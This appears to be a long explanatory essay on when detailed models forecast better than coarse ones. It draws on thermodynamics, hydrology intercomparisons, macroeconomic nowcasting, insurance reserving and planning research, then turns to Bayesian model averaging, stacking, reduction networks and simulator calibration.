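Suppose that careful analysis makes one useless device in twenty look workable, and that one proposed device in a million can beat the second law. By Bayes' rule, a device that passes the analysis has only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of working. If the second law were a rule of thumb that failed for one device in ten, passing the same analysis would make the device 69% likely to work. Whether to trust the law over the analysis therefore depends on how reliable the law has been compared with analyses of this kind.

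Citing only the second law against a device is circular when the question is whether the law has exceptions, but the case against the trapdoor has other support. Smoluchowski identified the missing motion, and the door failed in the same way in a simulation that didn't have the law built in. One simulated door doesn't prove that every door will fail, but the argument from the reversed film applies to any door that moves reversibly and is at the same temperature as the gas.

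The second law can also help locate a mistake in a simulation's rules. *The cost of compressible dynamics, time-reversibility, Maxwell's demon, and the second law* describes disks and a membrane that together behave like a successful sorting device. Their rules are wrong because they squeeze a range of possible states into a smaller one, whereas motion under Newton's laws preserves the volume of any such range.

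But the principle must apply to the system in question. *Maxwell's demon through the looking glass* describes two connected chambers of sand on a shaker. The grains can gather on one side, whereas a gas in equilibrium would spread evenly. Grains lose energy when they collide, so those in the fuller chamber jump less and escape less often. The second law still holds because the shaker keeps supplying energy, which the grains turn into heat, but the law doesn't imply an even spread here.

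Trust in the strict second law would also have misled a physicist about Brownian motion, the constant jittering of small grains in still water. If heat at a single temperature can never do work, water can't lift a resting grain against gravity. The molecular theory predicts that it will do so again and again, and that a grain one micrometre across will typically wander about seven micrometres in any given direction in a minute. Jean Perrin's experiments of 1908 confirmed the molecular account. Earman and Norton (1998), in *Exorcist XIV*, write that physicists widely agreed that such motion visibly violated the law, and that they later weakened the law to allow for it. (Fluctuation theorems now give the odds of such exceptions.)

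The strict law had an excellent record in 1900, but that record came from steam engines and other systems with enormous numbers of molecules. It therefore gave little reason to reject a prediction about a microscopic grain, though it was a good reason to reject a new design for a perpetual-motion engine.

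## Does a more detailed model forecast better?

People who forecast rivers, economies or insurance claims can run a coarse and a fine model on the same past events and compare the errors. A physicist in 1900 had no comparable record of how well the strict second law worked for microscopic grains.

A fine model can forecast worse than a coarse one, even though in theory it has the advantage. Suppose a shop has monthly sales figures and wants to forecast its total sales for the next quarter. If it knew exactly how monthly sales behave, the detail couldn't make its best possible forecast worse, because it could always add up the months and ignore the detail. But the shop has to estimate how sales behave from a limited record, and errors in that estimate can worsen the forecast more than the detail improves it.

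Grigoryeva and Ortega (2012) study this case of totals over time in *Finite sample forecasting with estimated temporally aggregated linear processes*. They find that it is sometimes best to estimate the model from the monthly data, convert both the model and the data to quarters, and then forecast. The improvement is usually moderate.

### Variance and bias

A forecast's mean squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. The bias is the average error, and the variance measures how widely the errors scatter around that average. Suppose a fine model forecasts each of the 25 parts of a total without bias, and its errors are independent, each with a variance of 4. Its forecast of the total is also unbiased, so its mean squared error equals its variance, 25 × 4 = 100. A coarse model forecasts the total directly with a variance of 49 and a bias of 6. Its mean squared error is 49 +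 36 = 85, so it does better despite its bias.

| Model | Variance of the total | Bias of the total | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 49 | 6 | 85 |
| Fine, each part with variance 4 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Fine, each part with variance 2 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| The same, but any two errors have a correlation of 0.1 | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Fine, each part with variance 2 and a shared bias of 1 | 50 | 25 | 675 |

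Measuring the parts more accurately makes the fine model forecast better than the coarse one, but only if the errors in the parts are unrelated. Unrelated errors largely cancel when we add up the parts, while shared errors accumulate. A shared bias of only 0.24 per part, which would be hard to notice in any one part, is enough to make the fine model worse again.

### River flow

Hydrologists call a coarse model of a river basin "lumped" and a fine one "distributed". A lumped model treats the whole basin as one unit with average rainfall and soil. A distributed model divides the basin into cells or small catchments, calculates the runoff from each, and usually routes the water downstream.

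The US National Weather Service used lumped models for its forecasts, and organised the Distributed Model Intercomparison Project to find out whether it should switch to distributed ones. Reed, Koren and colleagues (2004), in *Overall distributed model intercomparison project results*, compared twelve distributed models with a lumped one on basins in the southern Great Plains. For most combinations of distributed model and basin, the lumped model did better overall. But some distributed models clearly improved the forecasts of flood peaks in one basin, which Carpenter and Georgakakos (2006), in *Intercomparison of lumped versus distributed hydrologic model ensemble simulations*, identify as that of the Blue River in Oklahoma. The basin is long and narrow, so it presumably matters a lot there whether a storm falls near the outlet or far upstream, and an average over the basin loses this information.

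The second phase again used Oklahoma basins, with sixteen models and a benchmark made from two lumped ones, and added two basins in the Sierra Nevada. The table shows the share of pairings in which a distributed model improved on the lumped benchmark for individual storms.

| Phase | Volume of runoff | Height of the peak | Timing of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14% | 33% | 22% |
| Second, Oklahoma | 18% | 24% | 28% |
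| Second, Sierra Nevada | 12% | 24% | 41% |

The distributed models did worst on the volume of runoff, which depends least on where in the basin the water starts. *The distributed model intercomparison project* (Smith, Koren and colleagues, 2013) reports that no distributed model consistently beat the benchmark in the Sierra Nevada, though some may have tracked the moving line between rain and snow more accurately.

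Poor data explain part of this record. According to Smith, Koren and colleagues (2012), in an earlier paper also titled *The distributed model intercomparison project*, inconsistent rainfall estimates hampered the first phase, and some basins had few storms to test the models on. The Weather Service still began using a distributed model for forecasts in 2007. It also wanted information about soil moisture and places without a gauge, which a single figure for the whole basin can't provide.

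Comparing single forecasts can also miss an advantage that appears when the inputs are uncertain. Carpenter and Georgakakos took two of the project's basins and ran each type of model 100 times per storm, varying the rainfall and soil properties within plausible errors. The two types had performed about equally well over the calibration period, but for the selected storms, the distributed runs more often came close to the observed height and timing of the flood peak.

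Machine learning has changed the models but has not settled whether more detailed ones forecast better. *The Great Lakes Runoff Intercomparison Project Phase 4* (Mai, Shen and colleagues, 2022) compared models on river flow, evaporation, soil moisture and snow together, and a simple lumped model was among the good performers. On river flow alone, a neural network did better than all twelve conventional models, lumped and distributed.

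*Joint distribution of upstream runoff governs downstream river-discharge prediction uncertainty* (Ruparell, Hascoet and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison by using the same kind of neural network in both ways at 793 river gauges in Japan. In the lumped version, the network forecast the flow at each gauge directly. In the distributed version, it forecast the runoff from each small catchment, and a routing model carried the water downstream. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always forecasting the average flow, the median score was 0.87 for the lumped version and 0.84 for the distributed one. The comparison favored the lumped version, because the network was trained on whole basins and then applied to smaller pieces of them in the distributed version.

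The larger difference was in the error bars. A 90% interval should contain the observed flow 90% of the time, but at the median gauge the lumped version's intervals contained it only 68% or 78% of the time, depending on how the network represented uncertainty. For the distributed version, those figures fell to 29% and 36% when Ruparell and colleagues treated the errors in different catchments as independent. When they instead assumed that modelled runoff is too high or too low everywhere at once, the figures rose to 67% and 77%. For 25 equal catchments, assuming independence makes the error bar for the total one fifth as wide as assuming that the errors all go in the same direction.

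The case for distributed models is stronger where there is no gauge. In *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space*, Shams Eddin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) forecast rivers across Europe on a grid of cells less than two kilometres wide. Without a description of which cell drains into which, neighbouring cells could get inconsistent forecasts, which led to many false flood alarms. Adding the river network improved the forecasts, especially at ungauged places. The test did not include a lumped version of the same model, so it shows that connecting the cells helps, but not whether dividing a river basin into cells does.

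### National output and recessions

Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches studied the same problem in economics in their 1960 paper *Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?*. Using data on investment by large US corporations and on regional demand for fertilizer, they found that a single equation for the total could fit it about as well as separate equations for its parts combined, or better. They attributed this to economists not knowing the right equation for each firm. For example, an equation for one firm may leave out the state of the wider economy, which totals partly reflect. They compared how well the equations fitted past data, which is an easier test than forecasting.

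Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Nowcasting and aggregation*, tested the question on the growth of the euro area's output. Nowcasting means estimating growth for the current quarter before the official figure appears. A forecaster can fit one equation to the euro-area total, a separate equation to each of the 19 countries, or a single shared equation to all the countries' data. The last option is called pooling. (Making separate forecasts of the parts and the total agree is a further problem.)

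The paper derives upper limits on the squared error of each method. Let N be the number of countries, T the number of past quarters, and E a quantity that grows with the number of predictors that matter. Leaving out constants and some slowly changing factors, the limits contain these terms:

| Method | Error from estimating the equation | Bias from treating unlike countries alike |
|---|---|---|
| One equation for the total | E/(NT) | Yes |
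| One shared equation for all countries | E/(N²T) | Yes |
| A separate equation for each country | E/T | No |

All three limits also include a 1/N term for shocks that nobody could forecast. With 19 countries, pooling makes the estimation term 1/19 as large as it is for the total, because the shared equation is fitted to 19 times as many observations. Separate equations avoid the bias but have the largest estimation error. Pooling therefore helps most when the countries respond to events in similar ways and the record is short.

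Babii and colleagues conclude that pooling always beats forecasting the total directly. This conclusion is too strong, because a smaller upper limit on the error doesn't guarantee a smaller error. Their theorem also assumes that the countries are independent of each other, which is hard to accept for economies that share a currency and trade heavily.

Their own results are more mixed. The pooled models did worse than the model of the total before the COVID-19 pandemic, but always did better over the full period, which includes the pandemic. Separate country equations beat the model of the total in both periods if the countries were weighted suitably, and before the pandemic they reduced the typical error by up to 45%. Adding the countries' data to the equation for the total made its forecasts worse, probably because the equation then had too many coefficients to estimate. The real-time data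 start in 2015, so the pre-pandemic comparison covers about twenty quarters at most, and the full-period result depends heavily on a few extraordinary quarters.

Detail can be more useful for recognising a recession than for forecasting growth. Suppose output has two independent parts, and a recession lowers the growth of each by 2 points. Growth has a variance of 1 in the steady part and 15 in the volatile part. Total growth then falls by 4 points in a recession but has a variance of 16, so the fall is only one standard deviation. In the steady part alone, the fall is two standard deviations, which makes the recession easier to recognise there than in the total.

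Qin and Qu (2026), in *Regime-Switching Models for Disaggregated Data*, prove that adding two regime-switching series together preserves all the information about recessions only if their signal-to-noise ratios are equal. They also fitted the same kind of model to total US output and to 30 of its components for 1972 to 2019. The model of the total essentially missed the recession of the early 2000s, while the model of the components identified every official recession in the period. The comparison somewhat favored the components, because they excluded government spending, which doesn't fall in recessions, while total output included it. The method also uses later data to classify each quarter, so the results show that the components contain a clearer record of past recessions, but not that anyone could have predicted them.

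### Insurance claims

An insurer has to set aside money, called a reserve, for accidents that have happened but that it has not fully paid for. The traditional method uses only a table of total payments, arranged by the year of the accident and the number of years since. *Macro vs. Micro Methods in Non-Life Claims Reserving* (Charpentier and Pigeon, 2016) applies this method to a British motor insurance account covering seven years. For accidents in the first six years, the insurer paid about 89 in the second year for every 100 it had paid in the first. It paid 6.28 million in the seventh year for that year's accidents, so the method predicts that it will pay about 5.59 million for them the next year. Predicting the other remaining payments in the same way gives a total reserve of 28.7 million.

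A claim-level model uses each payment separately. Charpentier and Pigeon prove that in simple models, where all payments in the same cell of the table have the same predictors, the two methods give the same best estimate but different error bars. The coarse model must estimate 13 constants from the table's 28 known totals, and its typical error is about 1.7 million, or 6% of the reserve. The claim-level model became more precise than the coarse one once the account contained more than about 3,400 payments.

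The account did not include individual payments, so Charpentier and Pigeon simulated them by dividing each total at random. Their model also treats the payments as independent. If repair costs rose for everyone, all the payments would rise together. The narrower error bar would then be misleading, for the same reason as with the Japanese rivers.

Claim-level data are more useful when they contain information that the totals don't. When Charpentier and Pigeon added a simulated characteristic strongly related to the size of each payment, the estimated reserve fell to 20.5 million. An insurer with real information of this kind could estimate a very different reserve, although a simulation can't show which reserve would have been enough.

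### Plans and past projects

People also make detailed forecasts when they plan a project. They imagine the steps and estimate how long the project will take. The coarse alternative is to ignore the steps and base the estimate on how long similar projects took.

Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested such forecasts in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They asked 37 psychology students to predict when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 55.5, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Even when they assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only 49 days on average. In another study, the researchers had some students recall when they usually finished assignments and connect that record to the current assignment. About 60% of this group finished on time, compared with about 30% of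 students not given this instruction.

The students' plans had the same weakness as the shared-bias case in the table of 25 parts. Someone who leaves illness and interruptions out of every step will underestimate every step, and the errors add up. Past completion times include these delays without anyone having to list them.

Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found in 2004 that people who listed the components of a task before estimating how long it would take gave longer, less optimistic estimates. A more detailed plan can therefore be better, because writing down the steps reminds the planner of forgotten ones. But it still can't include delays that the planner would never think of.

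Large projects have a record at least as discouraging as the students'. In a 2002 study of 258 transport projects, Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl found that actual costs were on average 28% higher than estimated. They argued that promoters often underestimate costs deliberately. If so, neither a better plan nor a better record of past projects will help unless someone independent makes the forecast. Forecasting from past projects also requires deciding which ones are similar, and a new kind of project may have no good match.

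### When is detail worth having?

Detail improved forecasts of a total when the parts behaved differently and were measured well enough for a model to use the differences, as on the Blue River. The components of US output helped for the same reason, but only to identify past recessions, not to forecast them. For a question about one part, such as the flow at an ungauged bend of the river, even a mediocre fine model may be better than an accurate forecast of the total.

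A forecaster can withhold the last few years of data from both models, then test their forecasts of the quantity that matters against those years. But this test only covers conditions like those in the record. Suppose a city paves over half of a river basin. A lumped model's constants still describe the old landscape. A distributed model can represent the paved cells, but nobody has checked its rules for them in that basin. We can't tell from the models' past scores which will be more accurate now.

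### When policy changes the pattern

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that this problem is especially serious for governments. Relations between summary quantities depend on how people behave, and people change their behaviour when they expect a different policy. If a government relies on such a relation to choose a new policy, the relation may no longer hold under that policy.

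One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Here is a simplified version of the argument.

1. Suppose unemployment is normally 6%, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point, because firms mistake a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own products.
2. Inflation has averaged 2% for years, with random ups and downs, and everyone expects 2%. In years when it happens to be 4%, unemployment is 5%.
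3. An economist who has only these summary figures concludes that each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by half a point.
4. The government therefore raises inflation to 6% permanently, hoping to bring unemployment down to 4%.
5. People come to expect 6%. The inflation is no longer a surprise, and unemployment returns to 6%.

The coarse relation was accurate as long as the policy stayed the same. It lacked closure, in the sense used for the factory fleet, because it left out what people expected. Lucas wanted economists to model the tastes and technology behind people's decisions instead, since these should not change with policy.

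The 1970s seemed to support him. In the United States, inflation rose from about 5.5% in 1969 to 9% in 1975, while unemployment rose from 3.5% to 8.5%. However, oil prices had also risen sharply, so this was not a clean test. In 1982, Thomas Sargent offered evidence from four European countries that ended extreme inflation in the 1920s. Prices stabilised almost at once when governments credibly changed their policies, and he argued that far less output was lost than Phillips curves would have implied.

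Smaller policy changes have produced weaker evidence. The US central bank under Paul Volcker began a campaign against inflation in 1979 that should have shifted the Phillips curve if Lucas's effect was strong. Olivier Blanchard found in 1984 that the old relation had held up fairly well. Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the published tests in 1995 and found little support for the critique. Jesper Lindé replied in 2001 that the usual tests often miss the effect in samples as short as those economists have, even in simulated economies where it is present.

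Modelling individual decisions does not guarantee stable constants either. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer reported in 2003 that some models with forward-looking households and firms were less stable across changes in US monetary policy than simpler models based on past patterns. Many models of the kind Lucas recommended also represent all households by a single typical household, so they use a different theory of behaviour without adding much detail.

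Lucas was right that a good forecasting record under one policy doesn't justify trusting a relation under another. The evidence suggests such trust is riskiest when the policy change is large and people believe it will last. For a small adjustment within the range of past policy, a coarse model with a good record is still a reasonable choice.

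## Can a reasoner put probabilities on both models and average them?

Someone who can't tell which of two models will be more accurate may prefer to use both. The standard way to do this is Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model's forecast by the probability that the model is true. Let M₁, M₂ and so on be the models, y the data so far and x the event to forecast. Then

P(x | y) = P(x | M₁, y) × P(M₁ | y) + P(x | M₂, y) × P(M₂ | y) + …

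Under Bayes' rule, each model's weight is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood is the probability the model gave to the observed data, averaged over the possible values of any unknown constants.

*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (Steel, 2019) argues that choosing one model and ignoring the rest usually makes conclusions overconfident. One of its examples is whether capital punishment deters murder. Durlauf and colleagues found in 2012 that estimates ranged from about 21 lives saved per execution to about 64 lost, depending on what the model assumed about homicide. In research on economic growth, earlier studies that considered only a few models singled out either institutions or trade as the main cause, but studies that averaged over many more models found that institutions, trade and geography all mattered.

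The method suits these economic models because they are rival equations for the same figures. The formula is correct if the models are mutually exclusive, one of them is true, and all of them assign probabilities to the same data. A coarse and a fine model of the same system can violate each of these conditions.

### When one theory entails the other

A card drawn from a full pack is a heart with probability 1/4 and red with probability 1/2. We can't use these numbers to weigh "heart" against "red", because every heart is red. The same problem arises when a fine theory entails a coarse one.

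Tešić uses the ideal gas as his example in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*. According to the kinetic theory, the pressure of a gas times its volume equals two thirds of the total kinetic energy of its molecules. A bridge law links temperature to the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. Together, these entail the coarse gas law that pressure times volume is proportional to temperature for a fixed amount of gas.

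Suppose we take the bridge law for granted, and write F for the kinetic result and C for the gas law. C is true whenever F is, and it may also be true when F is false, say with probability a. Therefore

P(C) = P(F) + a × [1 − P(F)],

which can't be less than P(F). If F has a probability of 60% and a is 25%, C has a probability of 70%, and the two add up to 130%. No evidence can make F more probable than C, not even a direct observation of molecules. The hypotheses that do exclude one another are F (60%), C without F (10%) and neither (30%), and the last of these makes no forecast that we could average.

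Two models that make contradictory forecasts cannot both be literally true, so neither entails the other. But usually both are literally false. In the factory, each model gave the better forecast on a different question. It is hard to say what it would mean to assign either model a probability of being true.

### Ten observations

A coarse model also gives no probabilities to detailed data until someone completes it, and the choice of completion can decide which model wins.

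Suppose independent observations of a system each have one of four outcomes, a1, a2, b1 or b2, and a summary records only the letter, A or B. The fine model gives the four outcomes probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, so A and B are equally likely under it. The coarse model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. To compare the two models on detailed data, we have to divide the 0.7 between a1 and a2, and the 0.3 between b1 and b2. The table shows two ways to do this.

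| Outcome | Times seen in ten observations | Fine model | Coarse model, split evenly | Coarse model, split in the fine model's proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| a2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| b1 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| b2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

In summarized form, the data are seven As and three Bs. The coarse model gives this sequence a probability of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ = 0.0022, and the fine model gives it 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098. With equal priors, the odds are 2.3 to 1 for the coarse model, so its weight is 69%. The weighted average probability that the next observation is A is 0.69 × 0.7 + 0.31 × 0.5 = 0.64. The same calculation on the full data gives different answers for the two completions.

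| Data used | Completion of the coarse model | Odds | Chance that the next is A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | None needed | 2.3 to 1 for the coarse model | 0.64 |
| Full | Even split | 3 to 1 for the fine model | 0.55 |
| Full | The fine model's proportions | 2.3 to 1 for the coarse model | 0.64 |

The even split loses because eight of the ten outcomes were a1 or b1. The fine model gave that pattern 6.9 times the probability that the even split did, which outweighs the coarse model's better prediction of A and B. But the pattern is irrelevant to whether the next observation will be A.

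Collecting more data makes this worse. After 100 observations in the same proportions, the odds would be about 63,000 to 1 for the fine model, and the averaged chance of A would be 0.50, even though 70 of the 100 observations were A. Someone who kept only the summary would favor the coarse model by about 3,700 to 1 and forecast a 0.70 chance of A.

A reasoner who only wants to forecast A or B should therefore compare the models on how well they predicted A and B. This is safe here because the observations are independent. If a2 were usually followed by B, knowing that a2 had occurred would help to forecast A or B, and both models would need to use that detail.

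### When none of the models is true

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, sort problems by where the true model is. A problem is M-closed if the true model is one of the candidates. It is M-open if none of the candidates is true and nobody can write down the true one, perhaps because it is too complicated. (In M-complete problems, a true model exists outside the list, but people use the candidates because they are easier to calculate with or explain.)

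Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, reserve "M-open" for problems in which nobody can conceive of a true model. They point out that it is unclear what a prior means in any problem that isn't M-closed, because the reasoner doesn't believe any of the models. At most, a prior is the weight someone would give each model as a tool for prediction before seeing the data.

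When every candidate model is wrong, Bayesian averaging still produces weights, and as data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to the candidate closest to the truth. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a bell curve that has a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1. Their eight candidates are bell curves of the same width centred on 1, 2, 3, ..., 8. If n observations have an average of m, the odds of the candidate at 3 against the candidate at 4 are e^(n(3.5 − m)). For 100 observations with an average of 3.4, that is e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, so the forecast is centred on 3 although the data are centred on 3.4. An average of 3.6 would give the same odds in favour of the candidate at 4. These odds compare two wrong models, so they are not evidence that the favoured model is accurate.

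Near-duplicate models can also distort the average. When Yao and colleagues added copies of the candidate at 4 to the list, each with the same prior as the others, the weight on 4 grew and the forecasts got worse. This can easily happen when we compare models at two levels, because changing a few settings in a detailed simulator can produce many variants. In the example of the ten observations, suppose someone lists ten near-copies of the fine model, each with the same prior as the coarse one. On the summary data, the odds were 2.3 to 1 in favor of the coarse model. With the copies, they become 4.4 to 1 against it, and the chance of A falls from 0.64 to 0.54. One remedy is to reduce the prior weight of each model that closely resembles others. If the ten copies split a prior equal to that of the coarse model, the chance of A returns to 0.64.

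The weights also depend on the priors the modeller chooses for a model's unknown constants. Yao and colleagues give the example of a constant that probably lies between −1 and 1. A bell-curve prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 is almost flat over that range, so widening it to 100 hardly affects the model's forecasts. But it spreads the prior over ten times the range, which lowers the model's marginal likelihood about tenfold. Steel warns that this sensitivity doesn't disappear as the sample grows. The sensitivity matters here because a fine model usually has more unknown constants than a coarse one. If it has five more, widening the prior for each of them tenfold lowers the odds for the fine model by a factor of about 100,000.

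### Choosing weights by prediction

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which chooses the weights whose average of the models' predictions would have predicted the data best, regardless of which model is true.

1. Leave out one observation and fit each model to the rest.
2. Record the probability that each model gives to the omitted observation.
3. Repeat this for every observation.
4. Choose the weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none of them negative and all adding up to one, that maximise the sum over all observations of log(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …), where p₁ is the probability that the first model gave to the observation when it was left out.

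This scores the mixture as a whole, so a model can get weight by predicting well where the others predict badly. In the bell-curve example, a mixture with 60% of the weight on the candidate at 3 and 40% on the candidate at 4 is centred on 3.4. It is a little too wide, with a variance of 1.24 instead of 1, but closer to the truth than any single candidate. Adding copies of a candidate makes no difference, because any mixture that includes a copy can be made without it.

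Le and Clarke also give stacking a Bayesian justification. They prove that in M-complete problems, under certain conditions, the stacking weights come to minimise the expected error of the forecast as data accumulate. The proof doesn't extend to problems without a conceivable true model, because those problems have no true distribution over which to average the error.

In one test, Yao and colleagues simulated data that depended on 15 variables, each with a weak effect. When every candidate model used only one variable, stacking seemed to predict better than every other method they tried, even in small samples. In another version, the first candidate used one variable, the second used two, and so on up to 15, so the most detailed model was true. With enough data, stacking put all its weight on that model, but Bayesian averaging did not, even though the problem was M-closed. Yao and colleagues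 attribute this to the priors on the models' constants.

They also used stacking to predict which of 3,020 surveyed people in Bangladesh, whose wells contained unsafe levels of arsenic, would switch to a safe well nearby. Of eight models, a flexible one got most of the weight and the most complicated one got very little. The simplest model got 9%, although it is a special case of the flexible one. The flexible model's curve behaved oddly for people who lived very close to a safe well, and mixing in the simple model reduced this. Stacking can use a coarse model alongside a fine one that contains it, because its weights are not probabilities that the models are true.

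### Where stacking fails

For the ten observations, stacking on the summary data gives the coarse model all the weight and forecasts A with probability 0.70. That is overconfident, because seven or more As would occur in 17% of such samples even if the fine model were right. Bayesian averaging gives a more cautious 0.64. Yao and colleagues found that stacking was unstable in very small samples, and that their estimates of predictive accuracy were poor with fewer than about five observations per constant.

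Stacking doesn't solve the problem of completing the coarse model either. On the full data, with the even split, it gives the coarse model a weight of only 18% and A a probability of 0.54. The forecaster still has to decide which data to score.

With either method, the averaged forecast always lies between the lowest and the highest of the models' forecasts. For a visibly worn machine in the factory, the fine model predicts a 50% chance of breaking and the coarse model predicts 37%, but the truth is 55%, so no average can be right. For a new machine, a weight of one third on the coarse model gives exactly the true 19%, while for the whole fleet the coarse model needs all the weight. (Forecasters can let weights vary with conditions, but this would not help with the worn machine.)

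Le and Clarke describe a case in which an outcome is the sum of two unrelated effects and each model includes only one of them. If the weights must add up to one, stacking gives each model a weight of one half, and the forecast is half the size it should be. Without that rule, each model gets a weight of one, and the forecast correctly adds the two effects. Le and Clarke therefore drop the rule and also allow negative weights, arguing that a wider choice of weights can only improve predictions. With limited data, however, a wider choice can make predictions worse because it makes fitting noise easier. Negative weights can also produce negative probabilities, so Yao and colleagues require nonnegative weights that add up to one when they combine probability forecasts.

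Yao and colleagues would ideally build one larger model that includes the candidates as special cases, and they recommend stacking when that is too difficult. In the factory, the larger model would include both the bench tests and power surges.

### Linking the theories with a bridge law

Philosophers have also tried to represent two theories together instead of treating them as rivals. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Confirmation and Reduction*, use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show how the probability of one statement depends on others. Their subject is reduction, in which scientists derive a coarse theory from a fine one. The network contains this chain:

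fine theory → special version of it → derived coarse law → accepted coarse theory

For the gas, the fine theory is that molecules obey Newton's laws. With further assumptions, for example that molecules lose no energy when they collide, we get the special version, which relates pressure to kinetic energy. The bridge law turns this into the derived gas law. The derived law is identical to the accepted one here, but in other cases the two may only be closely similar.

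Before anyone finds such a derivation, the two theories are independent in the network, so evidence that bears on only one doesn't change the probability of the other. After the reduction, evidence for either theory also supports the other, as long as each statement in the chain makes the next one more probable.

Tešić found a fault in the link between the special version and the derived law. In the original network, the derived law is certain if the special version is true and impossible if it is false. The two statements then entail each other and must be equally probable. But a reduction should run in only one direction, and the gas law alone implies nothing about molecules. The original network is also built on the assumption that the bridge law is true, although scientists can doubt it and test it.

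His correction makes the bridge law a separate statement with its own probability b. If the special version and the bridge law are both true, the derived law is certain. Otherwise, it has some probability a between 0 and 1. His proof then gives

rise in the coarse theory's probability = rise in the fine theory's probability × s × b(1 − a) × t.

Here s is the probability of the special version if the fine theory is true, minus its probability if the fine theory is false. Similarly, t is the probability of the accepted coarse theory if the derived law is true, minus its probability if the derived law is false.

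Suppose new evidence about molecules raises the fine theory's probability from 50% to 80%. Let s and t both be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and let a be 0.2. If the bridge law is 90% probable, the coarse theory's probability rises by 14 points, from 55% to 69%. If the bridge law is 45% probable, the coarse theory's probability rises by only 7 points, from 40% to 47%.

Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues also ask when scientists should accept a proposed reduction, and compare the probability that both theories are true with and without it. In the example with the more probable bridge law, this probability is 39% before the new evidence. It would be 27% if the theories were independent and each was as probable as before. *Coherence and Reduction* (2021) applies three measures of how well two theories fit together, one of which is based on the ratio of these two probabilities. All three measures rise after a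 reduction if s and t are positive. Their agreement is reassuring because every measure philosophers have proposed has counterexamples, as van Basshuysen (2014) notes in *Nagelian Reduction and Coherence*.

However, a good fit between two theories is weak evidence that either is true. The theory of point-like molecules implied the law that an isotropic solid has a single elastic constant, so the two fitted perfectly, but experiments refuted both.

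### What should we doubt when theories conflict?

When a coarse and a fine model make different forecasts, Bayesian averaging and stacking produce a compromise forecast. The network doesn't produce a forecast, but it can help locate the mistake.

Suppose that, before an experiment, the special version of the fine theory has a probability of 90% and the bridge law has an independent probability of 60%. The experiment then refutes the coarse law that follows from them, so they can't both be true. The probability that both were true had been 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. The remaining 46% consists of 36% that only the special version is true, 6% that only the bridge law is true, and 4% that neither is. The probability of the special version therefore falls to 36/46, or 78%, and that of the bridge law falls to 6/46, or 13%. The bridge law loses more probability because it was less certain at the start.

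Weighing the models by probability is reasonable, but the result depends on the initial probabilities. The measured specific heats of air disagreed with the kinetic theory because of a fault in classical mechanics, but a physicist in 1870 would have been almost certain that classical mechanics was correct. That physicist would have calculated that the fault probably lay in the bridge law or the assumed shape of the molecules.

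The derived law may also conflict with the accepted one. The law derived from mechanics allows rare falls in entropy, while the strict second law allows none. If the derived law is true, the strict law is false, so t is negative. Evidence for molecules, such as Perrin's experiments on jittering grains, then lowers the probability of the strict law. If we instead state the second law as an approximation for large systems, t is positive and the same experiments support it. A reasoner therefore has to specify which systems thermodynamics is supposed to cover, and how large an error is acceptable, before putting a probability on it.

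## How should a detailed simulator's own error be allowed for?

Averaging two forecasts can't correct a fault that both models share. Someone who has measurements can instead keep one simulator and estimate its error by comparing its output with them. This comparison is necessary because most simulators, unlike an effective field theory, don't come with an error estimate.

The standard method dates from 2001, when Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, set out to correct for the faults that remain even when a simulator's parameters have their best-fitting values. One of their examples was a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. They describe each measurement as

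measurement = ρ × s(x, θ) + δ(x) + e.

Here s is the simulator's output. The conditions x are what the experimenter can set or observe, such as the distance from the leak. The parameters θ are unknown numbers in the simulator, such as the rate at which particles settle on the ground. The factor ρ scales the output to correct a simulator that is wrong by the same percentage everywhere. The model discrepancy δ is the difference between reality and the simulator's scaled output at its best parameter values, and it can change with the conditions. The measurement error e varies at random from one reading to the next. Many later versions fix ρ at 1, because it can be impossible to distinguish from a parameter that also multiplies the output.

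Nobody knows the shape of δ in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior, which is a probability distribution over functions, usually smooth ones. Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, define a Gaussian process as one in which the function's values at any finite set of points follow a joint bell-curve distribution. The analyst chooses an average, typically zero, and a rule for how the correlation between the values at two points falls as the points get farther apart.

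Suppose the discrepancy δ has a standard deviation of 0.3 everywhere, and an exact measurement gives δ = −0.2 at one point. At a nearby point, where the correlation with the measured point is 0.9, the expected discrepancy is 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.13. At a distant point, where the correlation is 0.1, the expected discrepancy is −0.02, with a standard deviation of almost 0.3. The correction therefore shrinks toward zero away from the data.

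A calibration then runs as follows.

1. Run the simulator for many combinations of conditions and parameter values.
2. If each run takes hours or days, fit an emulator to the results. This is a fast statistical approximation, often another Gaussian process, unlike the simple physical models that climate scientists call emulators.
3. Measure the real system under various conditions.
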